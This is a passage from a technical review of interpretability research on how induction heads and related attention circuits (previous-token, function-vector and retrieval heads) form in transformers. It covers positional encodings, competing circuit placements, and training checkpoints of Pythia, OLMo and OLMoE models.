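In a standard transformer, the previous-token head needs position information to identify the previous token. Attention alone does not distinguish near tokens from far ones, so designers add a positional encoding. This can be absolute, giving each position its own vector, or relative, making attention depend on the distance between two positions.

With absolute positions, "attend to the previous token" is many separate rules, such as "from position 57, attend to position 56". With relative positions it can be a single rule. Wang and Sato (2024), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, worked out what this does to learning in the trigger task of Bietti and colleagues. Let $P_t$ be the probability that a trigger first appears at position $t-1$. After one gradient step on each matrix, the strength of the previous-token rule is roughly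 proportional to

$$\frac{P_t}{t} \;\text{ at position } t \text{ with absolute positions,} \qquad \sum_t \frac{P_t}{t} \;\text{ everywhere with relative positions.}$$

The absolute rule for a late position gets a weak signal, and no other position adds to it. If the first trigger were equally likely anywhere in a sequence of 256 tokens, the relative rule's signal would be about a thousand times as strong as the absolute rule's at position 200, ignoring constants.

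Trained two-layer models differed as expected. With absolute positions, the first layer failed to attend to the previous token at most positions beyond 128, although the training sequences had 256 tokens. Such a model misses patterns that first occur late in the text. With relative positions, the first layer stored over 90% of the associations it needed. The two scores are not quite the same measure, since the first is based on positions and the second on trigger tokens, but the absolute-position model's failure in the second half of the sequence is clear.

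The relative version has its own weakness. In Wang and Sato's simplified encoding, it fails on tokens absent from training because the head links a distance of one position to each token it has seen. The absolute version links positions to positions and handles new tokens.

A transformer can also implement an induction head without positional encoding, and Wang and Sato construct one with three layers. The extra layer is needed because the model must first compute each token's position. It can do this because no position can attend to later tokens. If a head attends evenly to all tokens so far, a start marker gets a tenth of the attention at position 10 and a hundredth at position 100.

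An architecture's ability to represent a solution may not help much if training seldom reaches it. *Contextual Counting* (2024) trained transformers on a counting task, which does not need induction. The best model without positional encoding and the best models with rotary encoding used the same circuit, but training reached good solutions much more often with rotary encoding.

### Rotary encoding

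Most open language models now use rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When a query meets a key, only the difference between their angles matters. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$\sum_l A_l \cos\big(\theta_l\,(i-j) + \varphi_l\big)$$

where $\theta_l$ is a fixed rotation speed, typically between about 1 and 0.0001 radians per token. The query and the key determine $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$.

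In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined heads that attend at a fixed distance in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A previous-token head is such a head with a distance of 1. In these heads, the queries and keys point in nearly the same direction whatever the token, so $A_l$ and $\varphi_l$ hardly vary and only the distance matters. The heads therefore kept their pattern on random text.

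The fast and medium rotations did most of the work. A small calculation shows why. Suppose each term peaks at a distance of 1:

| Rotation speed | Score at distance 1 | At distance 2 | At distance 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The fast rotation separates the previous token from its neighbour, but it repeats after about six tokens. The medium rotation separates those repeats, while the slow one does not separate any of these distances.

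Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent produces fixed-distance heads in a shallow attention-only transformer with RoPE. They assume that the token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so that they share a common direction, and that the rotation speeds satisfy a condition that favours the chosen distance. The model in the proof is trained on regression from examples, so the result explains how such a head can form but does not cover the whole induction circuit.

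The matching step has the opposite requirement. An induction head should match a token whether it last occurred 20 or 2,000 tokens ago, so it needs components that barely change with distance. Over 1,000 tokens, the slowest rotation in the table turns by 0.1 radians, which changes its term by half a per cent.

*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) offers some indirect support. The study concerns retrieval heads, which fetch a requested fact from a long text and need not be induction heads. Switching off the 32 slowest of 128 dimensions in these heads cut a model's recall of a hidden passphrase from 100% to 18%, while switching off 32 random dimensions left it at 98%.

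Developers slow the rotations down for long contexts by raising a constant called the base. If this stopped retrieval heads from forming, models with a higher base should have fewer of them. Bayram found no such pattern in four models:

| Model | Base | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 10,000 | 42 of 1,024 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 of 1,024 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 500,000 | 87 of 1,024 |
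| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000,000 | 59 of 784 |

The models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the base. Two of them share a base of 500,000, yet one has nearly twice as many retrieval heads as the other.

The type of positional encoding can also affect where a model processes position. In an eight-layer RoPE model in *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025), accuracy on a synthetic task collapsed when one particular first-layer head was removed, while removing any head in the later layers had little effect. With relative encodings, including ALiBi, which penalises distant tokens, positional processing was spread over many heads.

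The positional encoding may also determine which version of the induction circuit a model can learn. In the alternative construction that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, the circuit fetches the position of an earlier token and moves it forward by one. GPT-2 adds absolute positions to its embeddings, so a head can pass them on. RoPE changes only the attention scores and never writes positions into the residual stream, which should make this construction much harder to learn. Nobody seems to have tested this, or to have trained the same language model with several encodings and compared when induction heads form.

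### When several circuits would do

With three layers of one head each, an induction circuit can sit in three places:

| Layers used | Copies the previous token forward | Matches and retrieves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | layer 1 | layer 2 |
| 1 and 3 | layer 1 | layer 3 |
| 2 and 3 | layer 2 | layer 3 |

All three circuits solve the task, so the data don't favour any of them. Musat and colleagues, whose experiment with two starting strengths was described earlier, mapped which circuit won across several thousand training runs. One strength was for layer 2 matching on layer 1's output, and the other for layer 3 matching on layer 2's output. All other useful directions started at zero. After training, they kept one circuit at a time and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

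The circuit in layers 1 and 3 seems to benefit from a strong match in layer 2, which it doesn't use. Like the circuit in layers 1 and 2, it doesn't fit the obvious guess that a circuit wins if its own parts start out strong.

What the circuits share helps explain the pattern. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 and the one in layers 1 and 3 use the same previous-token head, so progress on one partly helps the other, and the map has no sharp boundary between them. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 has sharp boundaries with both of the others. It needs layer 2 to copy the previous token, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs layer 2 to do the matching.

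The finished map can be used to predict the likely winner for many starting points, but Musat and colleagues found no simple rule that could replace it. They also made the problem much easier than usual by using plain SGD on sequences of only four pairs, fixing the value matrices in advance, and projecting the weights after every step back onto seven directions, the parts of the three circuits. In an ordinary transformer, thousands of starting weights vary at once and several circuits can form side by side. No one currently has a good way to tell from the initial weights which layers will hold the circuit.

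Two larger models in the same paper, each with five layers, learned two-hop induction, in which the model finds a match, takes the token that follows it and then looks up that token. The essential attention steps were in layers 1, 3 and 4 of one model and layers 1, 2 and 3 of the other. Other steps also contributed in both models. In the first, the four essential directions alone gave 59% accuracy and adding three more raised it to 92%, which shows that an idealised circuit can be present and still account for only part of what a model does. The paper's main text describes the gain from such additions as marginal, but these numbers contradict that.

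### Which features are needed

| Role | Features |
|---|---|
| needed for induction | a way to bring the preceding token into the match, some information about order, enough memory for the earlier tokens |
| needed only if nothing else does the job | a second attention layer, an explicit positional encoding, an MLP for long matches |
| makes formation faster or more reliable | smeared keys, relative positions, spare heads |
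| affects only where the circuit sits | the starting weights, when several layers could hold it |

Induction heads need two layers only in standard transformers. The match requires the preceding token, and an earlier attention layer is one way to supply it. The evidence for the entries in the third row is uneven. Smeared keys changed the timing in language models and spare heads changed it in the Omniglot task, but the case for relative positions rests on a small synthetic task and a one-step calculation. Greater model size in general does not belong in that row because it had no clear effect in the timing law.

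The last row applies only to circuits that are equally good. Starting weights also affect how long the plateau lasts and, in small models, whether the circuit forms at all during the training run. An architecture can also reduce how much copying induction heads need to do, as Godey and Artzi's separate copying component did, so a model with few of these heads may still copy well.

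## What checkpoints of large language models show

Most of the explanations so far come from small models, many of them trained on tasks that isolate induction. Some developers of large language models have published checkpoints from their training runs, so other researchers can look for the same events in them. Induction heads appear early in these runs, but published estimates of when they form differ by more than a factor of ten. The heads that perform induction at the end of training are often not the ones that did so first.

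### First appearance in three models

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined eight to ten checkpoints from each of three models: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The first two are ordinary transformers with about a billion parameters. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs, so it uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters for each token.

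The test sequences had 256 tokens: random filler, a pair A B, more filler and a final A. Xu defined a head's selectivity as its attention from the final A to B divided by its average attention to other positions, and counted the head as an induction head if its selectivity was at least 50. At this sequence length, a head passes if it puts roughly 16% of its attention on B. Because the test measures only attention, it covers matching but not copying.

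| Model | Earliest checkpoint examined | Induction heads first appear, according to Xu | Share of training by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million tokens | about 6 billion | 2% |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | about 10 billion | 0.3% |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion or earlier | at most 0.4% |

All three dates are better read as upper limits. The series of Pythia checkpoints goes straight from 1.1 billion to 6.3 billion tokens, but in a separate check of the threshold, Xu also tested step 1,000 (2.1 billion tokens) and found a selectivity of 125. Pythia's first induction head therefore probably passed the threshold between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. The paper's figures for OLMo are inconsistent. One of the three heads in the final circuit already passes the threshold at 2 billion tokens, the earliest published checkpoint, and a second passes at 10 billion.

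Xu also tracked the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head. The last column below gives the effective number of directions in which that head's output varied across the test sequences.

| Training step | Tokens | Selectivity | Directions in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.13 billion | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.54 billion | 0.2 | 27 |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 3.9 | 13 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 172 | 48 |
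| 143,000 | 300 billion | 182 | 28 |

The output became varied well before the head did induction, but this was probably not the hidden progress that the toy circuit predicts. At step 256 the head gave B only a fifth of the average attention, and heads that never became induction heads showed a similar early rise in variation. The measure seems to detect that a head has begun to use its context, but not what the head uses it for.

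These checkpoints also cannot show which half of the circuit forms first. In OLMo, previous-token heads reached Xu's milestone at 117 billion tokens, long after the first induction heads appeared. But that milestone requires 30 previous-token heads, and an induction circuit needs only one.

### Why published dates disagree

Even for Pythia alone, the dates range over almost a factor of eight:

| Source | Date for Pythia | What the date marks |
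|---|---|---|
| timing law of Aoyama and colleagues | about step 400 (0.8 billion tokens) | the score starts to rise |
| Yin and Steinhardt | about step 1,000 (2.1 billion) | the average score of the top heads has risen sharply |
| Xu | step 3,000 (6.3 billion) | first checkpoint in the main series with a head above the threshold |

The second row comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which used eight checkpoints for each of seven Pythia models. The three dates are compatible because they mark different points on the same steep curve, and the later two also depend on which checkpoints the researchers sampled. Other studies use the point of steepest rise, which gives another date. The date also depends on how many heads are required. For OLMo, it is 2 billion tokens for one head, 10 billion for two and 23 billion for three.

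Differences between models also widen the range of reported formation times. With a larger batch, the heads form after fewer steps but more tokens, so a token count is hard to interpret without the batch size. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) quote the original finding as 2 to 5 billion tokens, a third range in addition to the two that Olsson and colleagues gave.

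The timing law's prediction for Pythia depends on the batch and context sizes that Aoyama and colleagues list. Xu's token counts confirm these sizes, since 3,000 steps of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens come to 6.29 billion tokens. The versions of the law fitted to copying and to recall accuracy predict a slightly later rise, at about steps 425 and 450 respectively.

In Xu's data, the selectivity of the head that ended up strongest rose from 0.2 to 3.9 between steps 256 and 512, and at least one head had reached 125 by step 1,000. The prediction falls in the right interval, but this is a weak test because the interval spans a factor of two and Pythia 1B was one of the models used to fit the law.

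The law was fitted without OLMo and OLMoE, but their published checkpoints start too late to test it. OLMo processes about as many tokens per step as Pythia, so the law predicts the first rise at roughly step 400 or a little earlier, before the first published checkpoint at step 1,000. OLMoE's first published checkpoint is at step 5,000.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports that even Pythia's public checkpoints were too far apart to show induction heads forming. The researchers retrained the 14-million-parameter version and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. In these checkpoints, the induction score rises in a few heads while the others stay inactive.

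### Heads that stop doing induction

Xu screened all the heads again at every checkpoint, so the first induction heads can be compared with the final ones. The overlap, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one, was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 in OLMoE. Pythia's figures fit a circuit that had five heads at first and three at the end, with two in common, which gives 2/6. OLMo's circuit kept all its original heads and gained others.

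The choice of threshold does not explain this. The overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for thresholds from 30 to 100, and some of the changes were very large: OLMoE's two strongest induction heads fell in selectivity from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1. One of Pythia's final induction heads was below the threshold at first and ended with a selectivity of 113.

A head could lose its attention pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu also removed groups of heads and measured how often the model still predicted B. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

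| Heads removed | When induction heads first appeared | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: heads that later lost the pattern | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: the final circuit | not reported | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: heads that later lost the pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | −1.7 | −4.3 |

Pythia's former induction heads had become attention sinks, which put most of their attention on the first token whatever it is, and the model no longer relied on them for induction. OLMoE's two strongest former induction heads had become duplicate-token heads, which attend to the earlier occurrence of the current token (in the sequence A B … A, the first A instead of B). Removing one of these alone still lowered the score by 3.1 points. Removing a head that had always been a duplicate-token head and had never done induction lowered it by 3.2 points, compared with 0.5 for random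 heads in the same layer.

Xu takes this to mean that finding the earlier occurrence of the current token is a step in the circuit, though the standard version has no such step. It would fit the other construction, which Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2. But OLMoE is built like Llama, whose rotary encoding should make that construction hard to learn. Perhaps the duplicate-token heads only signal that the current token is a repeat. Either way, a search for the induction attention pattern misses some of the heads that induction depends on.

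### A function or a specific circuit

This turnover is a problem for the claim that training selects a particular circuit. The loss depends on what the heads compute together, not on which head does which part. Heads within a layer are interchangeable, because swapping all the weights of two heads leaves the model's output unchanged. But Xu also found changes across layers. In Pythia, for example, a leading head in layer 5 weakened to the threshold while one in layer 7 became strong.

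The explanations from small models can still account for why a match-and-copy mechanism appears and why it appears suddenly. However, turnover among heads limits any explanation of which ones form it. Random starting weights or competition between heads may determine which heads perform induction at step 1,000 but not which do so at step 143,000.

Tigges and colleagues found something similar in Pythia models for a different task, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. Individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same. This turnover may depend on model size. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports that induction heads in the 14-million-parameter Pythia model kept their role throughout training.

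Xu concludes that the ability itself is stable, but the accuracies suggest that the models became worse at this test after the heads first appeared. At that point, removing some of the heads lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so accuracy must have been above 10%. By the end of training, the models predicted B only about 4–5% of the time. One possible reason is that they had learned not to rely on a single match in otherwise random text, which would be sensible in natural language.

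### From copying to recognising a task

Yin and Steinhardt studied function-vector heads, a second kind of head that some induction heads may turn into. These heads encode the task that the examples in a prompt show. In "hot, cold; tall, short; big", the task is to give the opposite, so a model should continue with "small", a word it cannot copy from the prompt. To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer.

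One study of 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. The two groups did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. The two kinds of head were still related, since function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the strongest induction heads lowered accuracy on tasks shown by ten examples more than removing random heads did. But when they kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

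The result differed for the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for this score, although the difference shrank as models got larger. This agrees with Şahin and colleagues' finding that such scores mostly reflect copying.

In all seven Pythia models, induction scores rose sharply near step 1,000, while function-vector scores began to rise near step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and kept rising. Many of the final function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, and these scores declined as their function-vector scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change from a function-vector head to an induction head. They propose that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads, and that function-vector heads replace them because they work better.

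The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. Function-vector scores were low everywhere before step 16,000, so a change in the opposite direction could only have happened later, and eight checkpoints leave few chances to see it. Yin and Steinhardt also acknowledge that some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. They consider another explanation, in which function-vector heads do both jobs and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. But removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour still greatly reduces accuracy, which counts against this explanation.

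To test whether function-vector heads depend on induction heads, researchers would have to stop induction heads from forming and see whether function-vector heads still appear. The closest experiment is by Şahin and colleagues, whose model gained nothing from copying. Its accuracy on other tasks was nearly normal, which counts against a strict dependence. However, one strong prefix-matching head remained, and the accuracy may have come from a different kind of head.

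The two checkpoint studies might be describing some of the same heads. Xu tested only random sequences, which contain no task to recognise. On these sequences, a function-vector head might attend to the first token, and Xu's method would then classify it as an attention sink. Both studies include a Pythia model with a billion parameters, so it should be easy to check whether any of the former induction heads that Xu found became function-vector heads.

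### The late rise of retrieval heads in OLMo-2

Bayram also tracked retrieval heads, which fetch a requested fact from a long text, across 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. A head counted if, in more than 10% of cases, it attended most strongly to the passphrase hidden in the text when the model answered. The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion training tokens, then rose abruptly to between 300 and 449.

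This is probably a different phenomenon from the phase change, although it has a similar shape. It came after hundreds of times more training than induction heads usually take to form. About 100 retrieval heads already existed at the earliest checkpoint, at 84 billion tokens, so this was not their first appearance. The task also differs. An induction head finds an earlier match for the current token, but the question "What is the secret passphrase?" does not end with the token that comes before the passphrase in the text. An induction head could help only once the model had begun to write the passphrase.

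The rise may look abrupt partly because of how heads are counted. If many heads are just below the threshold and all strengthen slightly, the count jumps even though no new circuit has formed. Bayram found that the average size of the heads' query weights fell as the count rose, which would fit a change across the whole model. The finished model had only 87 retrieval heads, fewer than before the rise. Bayram warns that counts depend on the length of the test passages, but the counts for the finished model ranged only from 81 to 95.

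Other models do not show the same late rise. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) reports that models with 0.6 billion parameters already had four or five retrieval heads after 100 billion tokens. The models kept all of these heads through further training and gained only a few more. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), 24 of the 30 strongest retrieval heads were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens of additional training, and the overlap later stayed above 93%. OLMo-2's jump may therefore be specific to one training run.

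### One run, no intervention and few early saves

The same doubt applies to most of these results, because large models are expensive to train and so are rarely trained more than once. Xu had one run of each model. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that in a much smaller model, with 51 million parameters, six random starts led to different induction circuits. Which heads join or leave therefore probably varies by chance from run to run, even if turnover itself is general.

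Timing seems to vary less. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in 14-million-parameter Pythia models with different initialisations. Barez and colleagues cite a larger comparison in which capabilities generally emerged at similar stages, although some runs differed substantially. Baherwani and colleagues saw more variation in when Pythia models learned to continue a repeated string, but this ability requires more than the first previous-token head.

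Published models usually differ in data, optimiser and architecture all at once, so comparing their checkpoints rarely isolates the effect of any one. Pythia had more induction heads above the threshold at 6 billion tokens than OLMo had at 10 billion. This could be because Pythia was trained on the Pile, which is unusually repetitive, but any other difference between the two models could also explain it. Unlike removing heads from a checkpoint, the experiments that changed Pythia's training data tested how the heads formed, but only in models with at most 160 million parameters.

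Pythia has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, where most of the rise seems to happen. Saving every 20 steps from 200 to 1,000 would add only 41 checkpoints to a run of 143,000 steps, and would show whether previous-token heads, matching and copying develop in the order that results from the small models suggest.
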